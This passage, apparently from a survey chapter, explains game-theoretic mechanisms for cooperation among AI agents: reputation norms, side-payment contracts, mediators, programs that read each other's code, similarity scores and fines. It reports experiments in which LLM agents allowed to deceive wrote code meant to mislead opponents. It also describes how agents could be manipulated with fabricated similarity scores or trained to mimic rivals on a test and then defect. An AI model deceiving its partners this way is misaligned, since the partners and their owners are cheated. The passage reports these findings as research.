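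|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, an agent can punish a bad partner by refusing to help, without harming its own reputation or giving up the payoff that helping requires. Under Shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations spread to agents that did nothing wrong.

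In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation stable despite errors. They found eight, now known as the leading eight, which include Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Under all eight, an agent that helps a good partner gets a good reputation, even if its reputation was bad before, and an agent that refuses to help a good partner gets a bad one. A good agent can refuse to help a bad partner and keep its good reputation.

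These norms still work when a fair number of judgements are wrong. If each judgement is wrong with probability *μ*, Glynatsi and colleagues' condition for Simple Standing and Stern Judging becomes (1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*. In the cap game, cooperation is therefore still more profitable than defection if fewer than a quarter of judgements are wrong.

That result assumes everyone sees the same errors. If agents keep separate records, one may refuse a partner it considers bad, while an observer who considers that partner good sees an unprovoked defection. The two then disagree about the refusing agent as well as the partner, and such disagreements can multiply. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes graded scores instead of a simple good or bad label, so that one disputed act need not ruin a reputation. A platform can avoid much of the problem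 by publishing one shared record.

### Reputation among language-model agents

More detailed records help only if agents know how to use them. Tewolde and colleagues paired LLM agents with a new partner each round and showed them that partner's recent history. In one version, the history also covered how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on. In theory, this allows a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which agents punish only those who defected against agents in good standing. With simpler records, the researchers prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that agents would not carry out.

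In practice, the extra information did more harm than good, and both versions produced much less cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet, which gives an agent no reason to build a good record.

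Agents did much better in an experiment that let them choose their partners. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet and tested it with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1. It can share its opinion with other agents as gossip, and it decides whether to keep or cut its link to the partner. The agents are prompted to do all this, with no fixed formula for the scores.

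Ren and colleagues tried three settings. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor entrusted money to an agent that could break its promise about how to share the returns. The table shows the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
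|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputation | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for Qwen3 plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These effects are large, but in the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and only ten as self-interested. Altruism alone did not sustain cooperation, since the cooperation rate fell to 0.09 without RepuNet. The rate of 0.93 with RepuNet suggests that many self-interested agents cooperated too, although some of the difference could come from isolated defectors playing fewer rounds.

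Agents did almost as well without gossip, when they judged partners only by their own encounters. RepuNet is therefore better evidence for direct reciprocity combined with partner choice than for punishment by strangers. Partner choice also lets an agent walk away from a defector instead of defecting in return, which would leave a misleading entry in the agent's own record.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises RepuNet's reliance on altruistic agents and tests gossip among agents that are all self-interested. In its system, ALIGN, agents publish open-ended messages about their partners in tones of varying severity. Cooperation and total welfare were consistently higher with gossip than without it, and the group gradually shut out persistent defectors. The paper also reports that simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the messages, and that agents filtered out some false gossip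 by comparing it with their own experience. Models with stronger reasoning followed their incentives more closely when deciding whether to cooperate, while chat models often cooperated even when it did not benefit them. This suggests that reasoning need not undermine cooperation when a bad reputation reduces an agent's payoff.

Newcomers remain a problem for any reputation system. Nowak and Sigmund's winning strategy trusts players who have no record, which gives a defector one chance to cheat, or many if it can start again under a new identity. Distrusting newcomers prevents this, but honest newcomers must then build a good reputation by cooperating with partners who defect against them. Some LLM agents also damage their own records at the start. In the first round of Tewolde and colleagues' reputation experiments, before any agent had a history, all the models except the two Gemini versions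 defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game.

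## Contracts and side payments

An agent with no track record can still win a stranger's trust if it can bind itself to pay a penalty for defecting. Economists call a transfer between agents that depends on their actions a side payment. A contract makes the side payment binding and can work even between agents that meet only once, but something has to enforce it.

### How a payment changes the game

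Suppose Bill and Rose agree, before they decide about their caps, that a lone defector will pay its victim an amount *x*. The payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | *x*, 3 − *x* |
| **Agent defects** | 3 − *x*, *x* | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − *x* by defecting. Against a defector, it earns *x* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases once *x* exceeds 1, so it becomes the dominant strategy. The platform's payment of 1.5 in the earlier example met this condition. No money changes hands when both cooperate, so a contract that works requires only the effort of arranging it.

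Rewards for cooperation produce the same payoff table as damages for defection. If each agent promises to pay *x* whenever the other hands over its cap, the payments cancel when both do so, and a lone defector still pays *x* to its partner. But Bill can promise Rose a reward without her consent, whereas he needs her consent to make her liable for damages.

### Coase's argument

The idea that such payments can solve social dilemmas goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, agents whose actions affect each other will agree on contracts that produce an efficient outcome. In the cap game, Rose loses 1 by handing over her cap and Bill gains 2. If he pays her anything between 1 and 2 for it, both are better off than if she keeps it.

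Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, confirm Coase's argument for cases where only one party harms the other, as when a steel mill pollutes the air around a laundry. The laundry pays the mill just enough to cut its output to the level that is best for the two together. But in a social dilemma each agent can harm the other, so each has reason both to pay the other and to seek payment. Jackson and Wilkie show that Coase's argument can then fail, even when the agents know all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing and every promise is binding.

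In the model, both agents announce promises at the same time and then play the game. The main example is a prisoner's dilemma about contributing to a public good. The table lists the first agent's payoff and then the second's, under three sets of promises.

| Promises | Both contribute | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | −1, 4 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
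| Each pays 2 for the other's contribution | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The first agent instead pays 1.1 for every contribution, including its own | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

In the second row, neither agent gains by withholding its contribution, which appears to support Coase, but the first agent can do better by changing its promise. In the third row, it also promises to pay the second agent if it contributes itself, which makes contributing unattractive to it. The second agent, expecting no contribution from the first, contributes because it gets 0.1 instead of 0. The first agent ends with 2.9 instead of 2, and total welfare falls from 4 to 3.

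Either agent can secure a payoff of almost 3 by paying its partner to cooperate and then free-riding. Mutual cooperation yields only 4 in total, which is too little to give both agents that much, so one of them will always want to change its promise. In every equilibrium of this game, the agents choose their promises at random and the outcome is inefficient.

Unilateral promises can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under some payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues go too far when they summarise the result as showing that such promises will not achieve it. In another prisoner's dilemma from Jackson and Wilkie, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0. In this game, a defector must pay its partner 1 to make cooperating as good as defecting. That leaves the defector with 3, no more than it gets from mutual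 cooperation.

The cap game also passes this test, but barely. An agent that keeps its own cap and pays its partner 1 for the partner's cap ends with 2, the same as under mutual cooperation. If a lone defector earned 3.1 instead of 3, it would end with 2.1 after the payment, and cooperation would no longer survive. A platform that lets agents write their own promises would have to know their payoffs very accurately to predict whether they will cooperate.

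Promises of payment can even damage a game that had a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of two drivers heading for each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2, which is the best total. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. If they crash, each gets −10. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The promise makes swerving so bad for the first driver that going straight becomes dominant. The second driver then has to swerve, and the first never pays the 20.

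### Why consent matters

Jackson and Wilkie's agents can promise payments without anyone's approval. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows that letting recipients refuse payments is not a sufficient remedy if agents must decide in advance which payments they will accept.

He uses the same public goods example. For both agents to contribute and get 2 each, a lone defector must owe its victim at least 2, and the victim must have agreed to accept the payment. An agent that knows this can lower its promise to 1.5, refuse all payments to itself and defect. The other agent still contributes, because it ends with 0.5 instead of 0, and the defector keeps 2.5.

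Cooperation becomes possible once an agent's acceptance can depend on what the other agent offers. Each agent then accepts only the agreed promise. If an agent changes its promise, no contract forms and both agents defect, so it gains nothing by the change. With more than two agents, Yamada's solution also makes every payment depend on everyone's acceptance.

Consent also protects agents from payments that would make them worse off. In a game that Geffner and colleagues use, two players each choose A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A and −2 each if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. Both choosing B gives the highest total, but the second player will not choose B unpaid. Once the first player is committed to B, however, the second gets −2 by choosing A, so a payment of just over 1 is enough to make it choose B. The second player would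 then end with slightly more than −2, which is worse than the 0 it had before any payment was offered.

If either player can void all the payments after seeing them, the second player can hold out for a better deal. For instance, the first player promises 6, both choose B, and they end with 4 and 3. Geffner and colleagues show that this veto lets players reach any division of the maximum welfare that leaves each of them better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. But they consider the veto unrealistic because it lets a player cancel other players' binding contracts.

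Alternatively, the players can commit in small steps, adding payments up to a fixed cap in each round and continuing only if everyone agrees. With a cap of 1, the first player can build up the promise of 6 over six rounds. If anyone departs from the plan, the players stop and both choose A. The cap makes this threat credible because it prevents a cheater from making one promise so large that choosing A together would stop being an equilibrium.

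Geffner and colleagues prove that a small enough cap works in any finite game, apart from rare borderline cases, and supports nearly the same outcomes as the veto. Smaller steps require more rounds, which should matter less to software agents than to people. The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but the players must still find one and agree on how to divide the gain. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division, such as equal shares, for players that reach no explicit agreement.

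Another remedy is to remove the incentive to make further promises. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a joint contract that splits the total payoff evenly in every outcome, so that whatever helps one agent helps the other. In the cap game, a payment of 1.5 does this, since the agents get equal payoffs whether neither, one or both defect. A payment of 1.1 would also make cooperation dominant but would leave the agents' interests partly opposed. A contract could also forbid its signatories from making other promises to each other.

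### A contract stage for learning agents

The contracts described so far apply to a single decision, but most tasks involve many decisions whose effects build up. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds contracts to Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their joint actions affect both their rewards and the situation they face next. The agents in its experiments are reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so the results bear only indirectly on LLM agents.

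Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract from a permitted set. The contract specifies how much reward each agent will give up or receive for every combination of actions in every situation, and the transfers add up to zero. The other agents then vote at the same time. If all accept, the transfers apply automatically throughout the game. If any agent rejects the contract, the agents play the original game.

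The main theorem is that if the permitted set of contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game maximises social welfare. A rich set includes contracts that fine any agent that departs from the welfare-maximising plan more than it could gain by departing. It also lets the proposer adjust the transfers so that every other agent does slightly better than it would without a contract. The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest, because the proposer keeps the remaining welfare and so does best by making the total as large as possible.

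In the cap game, each player expects a payoff of 1 without a contract. Rose can propose a contract in which both hand over their caps, Bill pays her 0.9, and anyone who keeps their cap pays the other a large fine. Bill accepts because he ends with 1.1, while Rose ends with 2.9. The outcome is efficient, but Rose takes nearly all the gain because she made the offer. A designer who cares about egalitarian welfare would have to restrict which contracts agents can propose, or let them take turns proposing.

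The theorem assumes that every agent can see the full state of the game and everyone's actions. The set of contracts must also include fines large enough to deter every possible deviation. Finally, only one agent can propose contracts, which avoids the competing promises that cause problems in Jackson and Wilkie's model.

The proof also assumes that agents accept any contract they strictly prefer to having none. This is reasonable when only one agent has to respond, because its vote decides the outcome. When several agents vote at once and all must accept, an agent that expects someone else to reject the contract gains nothing by accepting it, so everyone rejecting it is also an equilibrium, unless the designer rules this out by assumption or has the agents vote one after another.

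Reinforcement learners can find it hard to discover a contract even when it would benefit all of them. Early in training, agents don't know how to act under a contract and gain little from signing one, so they may learn to reject contracts before learning how to benefit from them. Christoffersen and colleagues address this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), which trains agents in two stages. It first imposes varying contracts without a vote, so that agents learn how to behave under each. The agents then learn which contracts to propose and accept, since they can now judge each contract by how well play goes under it.

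The experiments began with single-move games, including a prisoner's dilemma that is the cap game with every payoff lowered by 3 and a transfer of 1.5. Contracts led selfish learners to cooperate in these games. The other environments ran over many steps:

- In a shared orchard, apples grow back more slowly once few are left. The contract charges agents for picking apples where they are scarce and divides the money among the others.
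- In a pollution problem, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. The contract makes the other agents pay for cleaning.
- In a traffic problem, cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. The contract lets the ambulance pay cars that give way.

Learners trained with MOCA achieved higher total reward in these environments than selfish learners without contracts. But the researchers had already identified the harmful behaviour and written the form of the contract, so the agents only had to agree on the size of the payment. This is much easier than finding the problem and drafting a rule themselves.

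*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, shows that permitting a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare in equilibrium, even when agents see only part of the situation. But this also gives learners more contracts to explore. LLM agents can at least read a proposed contract before they try it, although studies disagree about how well contracts work for them compared with other mechanisms.

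Agents may also have to learn how large a payment should be. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses a payer that does not know the preferences of the agent it wants to influence. The payer first tests which payments change the agent's choices, then uses the results to steer the agent towards actions that benefit both. Under assumptions about how the agent learns and explores, the average welfare loss shrinks towards zero over time. Only one side acts in this model while the other pays, so it covers the one-sided case, where Coase's argument was already well supported.

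### What enforcement requires

All these results assume that agents cannot escape their promises. Jackson and Wilkie mention courts, reputation and a bond held by a third party as ways to ensure this. Each requires someone to establish what the agents did. A court or platform can see whether an agent delivered a file, but may be unable to tell whether the agent checked the contents carefully. When effort is hidden, payments can depend only on results. Hidden effort is also a problem for LLM agents that write contracts.

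Actions can be difficult to put into a contract even when they are visible. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a contract covering every combination of actions in every situation is burdensome to write, and proposes that agents transfer part of their rewards instead. In the cap game, suppose each agent gives a fixed share *s* of its payoff to its partner. Defecting raises the agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2, so after the transfers the agent keeps 1 − *s* of its gain and receives 2*s* less from its partner. Cooperation is therefore dominant when *s* exceeds one third. This scheme doesn't require a definition of defection, but someone has to verify the payoffs because an agent can profit by hiding some of its earnings.

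The payment must also be worth something to both sides. Tewolde and colleagues note that value often does not transfer, for example when an owner is emotionally attached to an item that means little to anyone else. If a victim in the cap game values each unit at only half of what the payer loses, a payment of 1.5 is worth 0.75 to the victim, less than the 1 it would get by defecting as well. Mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium because defecting against a cooperator still earns only 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, but an agent that doubts its partner no longer has a reason to cooperate. The payment would have to exceed 2 to make cooperation dominant again.

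A fine does little to deter an agent that has no money or can disappear after defecting. Escrow solves this by collecting the money before the trade. Bill and Rose could each deposit 1.5 with a third party, which returns the deposits if both hand over their caps and gives a lone defector's deposit to the victim. If the third party misses most defections, each agent must deposit many times what it gains from the trade to deter defection.

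Software can hold the deposits and release them according to a fixed rule, so the agents don't have to trust a person with the money. This works best when the transaction is digital, such as a payment for a file whose contents a program can check. If the contract concerns a physical cap, the program depends on someone to report whether it arrived, so an agent that controls the report also controls the payment.

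A neutral third party can also ease the problem of competing promises. With only two agents, either can cancel the other's promise by promising the same amount back. Jackson and Wilkie show that adding a third player, even one with no moves of its own, lets the agents support any efficient outcome that both like at least as well as an equilibrium of the original game. An agent can commit itself by promising to pay each of the other two a large sum if it defects. Its partner would have to promise back both sums to cancel this commitment, but would receive only one. This protection fails if the partner and the third party act together, because together they receive both sums and can return them.

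## Mediators and other conditional commitments

Contracts deter defection with payments, so the agents need something of value to transfer and someone to collect it. An agent can do without payments if it can bind itself to cooperate only when its partner does. In the cap game, this commitment from Rose is enough if Bill chooses after her, but the result is less clear when both commit at once. If each promises to copy the other, they could both hand over their caps or both keep them. If Bill promises to copy Rose and Rose promises to do the opposite of Bill, no outcome satisfies both promises.

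*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. Each advertisement must then state a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might publish, so the two advertisements always determine both prices.

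### A mediator in the cap game

A mediator can provide such a commitment for both agents at once. Suppose Bill and Rose can each hand over their cap, keep it, or delegate the decision to a mediator with a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator hands over both caps. If only one delegates, the mediator keeps that agent's cap. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Partner delegates | Partner hands over | Partner keeps |
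|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent hands over** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent keeps** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner delegates, an agent earns 2 by delegating, 1 by keeping its cap and 0 by handing it over directly. If the partner hands over its cap directly, delegating and keeping both earn 3, and handing over earns 2. If the partner keeps its cap, delegating and keeping both earn 1, and handing over earns 0. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, since it never earns less than either alternative and earns more than keeping when the partner also delegates.

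In repeated play, a defector gains 1 before its partner can respond. With a mediator, it never gains that 1 from an agent that delegates, because the mediator does not hand over a cap to any agent that did not delegate. The threat to withhold the cap is credible because the mediator follows its rule automatically.

Delegating to the mediator is voluntary. Kalai and colleagues call a commitment voluntary if an agent can still play the original game as it likes, and if no one else's commitment can depend on which action it then takes. The second condition is why the mediator keeps Rose's cap even if Bill, acting alone, was going to hand his over. Because agents are free not to delegate, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. An agent that is certain its partner will keep its cap earns 1 whether it delegates or not, but any chance that the partner will delegate makes delegating the better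 choice.

The agents must trust the mediator. Suppose that, with probability *ε*, it gives away an agent's cap and gets nothing in return. Delegating then earns 2(1 − *ε*) against a partner that delegates, which is still more than the 1 from keeping if *ε* is below one half. But against a partner that keeps its cap, delegating earns 1 − *ε*, which is less than 1. Delegating is therefore no longer weakly dominant if an agent has even slight distrust of the mediator, and the agent must also believe that its partner is likely enough to delegate. The mediator must also control the action, or an agent could delegate and then keep its cap anyway.

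### The commitment folk theorem

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of mediators in a 2009 paper. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise one of its main results, which is that every symmetric game, where the players' roles are interchangeable, has a mediator that achieves the highest social welfare and makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The agents only need to tell the mediator whether they are joining.

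For any finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of voluntary commitments whose equilibria cover the same payoffs as the folk theorem for repeated games, even though the agents play only once.

In the construction, each agent submits a fallback action, a random number between 0 and 1, and a plan for both agents, which may assign probabilities to several outcomes. If the two plans match, the agents add their numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to pick an outcome from the plan. Neither agent can bias this draw, because the result is uniformly random as long as the other agent's number is. If the plans differ or either agent opts out, each agent's fallback applies. In equilibrium, each agent's fallback holds the other to the payoff that other agent could guarantee itself, so neither gains by submitting a different plan.

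The shared random draw matters when the best outcomes are unequal. In one of the paper's examples, two players earn 2 each if both fight, but if only one fights, that player earns 10 and the one who gives way earns 0. If the draw decides who gives way, each player earns 5 on average, which neither could reach alone.

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this theorem allows lopsided outcomes as well as fair ones. Kalai and colleagues expect non-binding talk to help agents agree on a plan. Such talk is useless in the original dilemma, but it can work here because an agent that expects its partner to submit a particular plan has a reason to submit the matching one.

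### A mediator that learns its rule

A designer can write the mediator's rule by hand for the cap game, but not for a long game whose best strategy is unknown. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained a mediator by reinforcement learning alongside selfish learning agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding the mediator for the total payoff of the agents that had delegated was enough to produce cooperation. The agents delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate 98% of the time when both agents had delegated and at most 1% when only one had.

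This objective fails with three players because two of them can profit from cooperating while the third free-rides. In Ivanov and colleagues' version of the public goods game, the organiser doubles the pot instead of multiplying it by 1.5. If two players delegate and the mediator contributes for both, they end with 1.33 each, more than the 1 they would have if nobody contributed. The third player ends with 2.33, more than the 2 it would get by delegating too.

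One remedy is a mediator that contributes only if all three delegate, but then a single stubborn or faulty agent stops all cooperation. Ivanov and colleagues wanted the mediator to do as well as possible for smaller groups too, so they added two constraints:

- An agent that delegates must expect at least as much as it would get outside.
- An agent that stays outside must not expect more than it would get by joining.

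During training, the mediator estimates what each agent would earn inside and outside the group. If an agent would earn too little by joining, the mediator puts more weight on that agent's payoff. If an agent would earn too much by staying outside, the mediator puts a negative weight on the outsider's payoff and contributes less often when the group is incomplete. In the three-player game, the best rule is to contribute with probability 0.75 when two agents have joined. The outsider's expected payoff is then exactly 2, so it no longer gains by free-riding. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.77.

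The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does.

| Players | No mediator | Mediator rewarded for welfare only | Mediator with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The first constraint matters when maximising welfare would sacrifice one of the agents. Ivanov and colleagues added an action to the cap game that lets the second player give up everything so that the first gets 5. This total exceeds the 4 from mutual cooperation, so the mediator without constraints chose the sacrifice, and the second player stopped delegating. With the constraints, the mediator mixed the sacrifice with mutual cooperation, and both agents delegated at least 98% of the time. Ivanov and colleagues call such a mediator fair because no agent does worse than it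 would alone. That is a low standard, because the welfare-maximising mix gives the first player 3.5 on average and the second only 1, which is what the second would get from mutual defection.

The mediator can achieve more if agents delegate for longer. In a game with two stages, cooperation lowered one agent's payoff by 1 in the first stage and raised it by 2 in the second. This agent delegated in the first stage 1% of the time when agents could decide at each stage, and 99% when they had to delegate for both stages or neither. Longer delegation also requires more trust, because an agent cannot leave as soon as the mediator treats it badly.

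These were small games, and the learners needed many rounds of trial and error. LLM agents can read a mediator's rule instead. Mediation was one of the two most effective mechanisms in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other's decision rules may not need a mediator. In 2004, Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each agent submits a program to play for it. Each program receives the other's source code as input and chooses an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither agent can gain by replacing its own.

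*Program Equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge) gives the simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Bill and Rose both submit this program in the cap game, each earns 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program keeps her cap and he earns at most 1.

The rule is brittle because it compares text. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one has an extra comment or a different variable name. Agents with different owners would have to agree on the exact code beforehand, and any later update to one copy would end the cooperation.

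Sturdier programs check what the other program will do. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. When two such programs meet, a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that both proofs exist, even though each seems to depend on the other. The programs can therefore cooperate even if their code differs, and they still defect against a program that always defects.

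A program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019 simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without simulating with a small probability *ε*. In the cap game, a program that always defects against this design earns 3 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2*ε* on average. This is less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating if *ε* is below one half. The threshold matches the one for repeated play, because each further simulation takes the place of another round.

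None of this works directly on an LLM agent, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which its owner may want to keep secret and a partner could not interpret anyway. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) adds that if two neural networks read each other, at least one would have to take in a network as large as itself, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. However, an LLM agent can write a short program to act for it. The partner then needs assurance only that the program it reads is the one that will run.

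### What language models did in open-source games

Language models read programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict from code whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the class names didn't reveal the strategy, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Programs that use randomness were harder to predict. The test doesn't measure whether models can distinguish a program that always cooperates from one that punishes defection, which a cautious partner would need to know, because both get the same label.

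*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper on the same idea, also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. An agent with such an interpreter would not need identical text or a formal proof, but it could misjudge a program written to mislead it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this risk by having agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play two games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can collect coins of their own colour or their opponent's. Each pair played ten matches, and before each new match the agents could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to use deception where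 it helped.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. They did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The agents that avoided exploitation lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the other two types, because they often wrote defences against the last program they had seen.

The programs relied less on reading each other's code after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from the game being repeated. A one-shot game would test program equilibrium more directly, because a program could cooperate conditionally only by reading the other's code.

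Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of non-exploiting agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so readable code allowed cooperation but did not guarantee it.

### Cooperation between similar agents

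Oesterheld and colleagues require agents to reveal only a single number, which measures how different their policies are. In the simplest version, each owner submits a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn independently for each agent from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

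If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both agents always cooperate. Suppose Bill lowers his threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap rises to 0.1, so his agent now cooperates 80% of the time and Rose's 90%. Bill saves 1 whenever his agent defects and loses 2 whenever Rose's does, so on average he gains 0.2 and loses 0.2. The equilibrium therefore only just holds in the cap game. If each player valued the other's cap at 3, Bill would still gain 0.2 but would lose 0.3.

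If the measure is well chosen, a single number for how much two agents differ can support every outcome that full access to each other's code can. Some measures can also rule out lopsided outcomes. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs if the measure treats them alike and meets some further conditions.

Learning to use the number is harder. Randomly initialized neural networks that trained against each other ended up defecting in all 26 runs. When Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, on a scale where full cooperation earns −1 and full defection −5.

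Kundu and colleagues tested a simpler signal with LLM agents. They instructed each model to maximise its points and told it that its partner's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. This percentage is fixed before the agent chooses, so defection is still dominant by standard reasoning. In the threshold example, by contrast, an owner that submits a less cooperative policy also changes the reported difference, and the partner responds.

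Cooperation makes sense only if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose, an approach called evidential decision theory. Suppose an agent believes that if it switches from defecting to cooperating, a similar partner will switch too with probability *b*. In the cap game, cooperating earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so the agent should cooperate if *b* exceeds one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice does not cause its partner's choice.

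Six of the nine models behaved roughly as this calculation predicts. They defected at a score of 0% and began to cooperate every time at a score between 60% and 80%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of a partner's cooperation, which lowers the threshold, the models they retested mostly cooperated at lower scores. Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose almost at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all above that. Similarity scores had much less effect in the three-player public goods game.

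Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. Cooperation changed little from one test to another. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified the random scores as meaningless, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

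Scores based on real behaviour can also be misleading. When models judged their own similarity to others from written answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. GPT-5.4 mini also scored as similar to other models on tests of moral judgement and personality, although it defected whatever the score. A partner that trusted such a score would hand over its cap and get nothing back.

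Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores. An owner might also manipulate them with a genuine score, by training its agent to give the same answers as its rivals on the published test but still defect when dealing with them.

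## Monitoring, fines and peer punishment

Mediators and readable programs work only if they control an agent's move. On many platforms, agents instead act as they like, and the platform finds out afterwards what they did, often imperfectly. The platform can still deter defection with fines, but it will miss some defectors and fine some honest agents.

### How large a fine must be

Economists developed the theory of fines mainly to study crime. According to *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), Gary Becker first stated the problem formally in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of that work, Becker treats both the chance of catching offenders and the punishment as things the state chooses.

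Suppose a platform monitors the cap game. It fines a defector with probability *p* and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*. If the partner cooperates, an agent expects 3 − *pF* from defecting and 2 − *qF* from cooperating. Cooperating is better if

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*,

where *g* is the defection gain, here 1. If the partner defects, the two payoffs are 1 − *pF* and −*qF*, which gives the same condition. A large enough fine therefore makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

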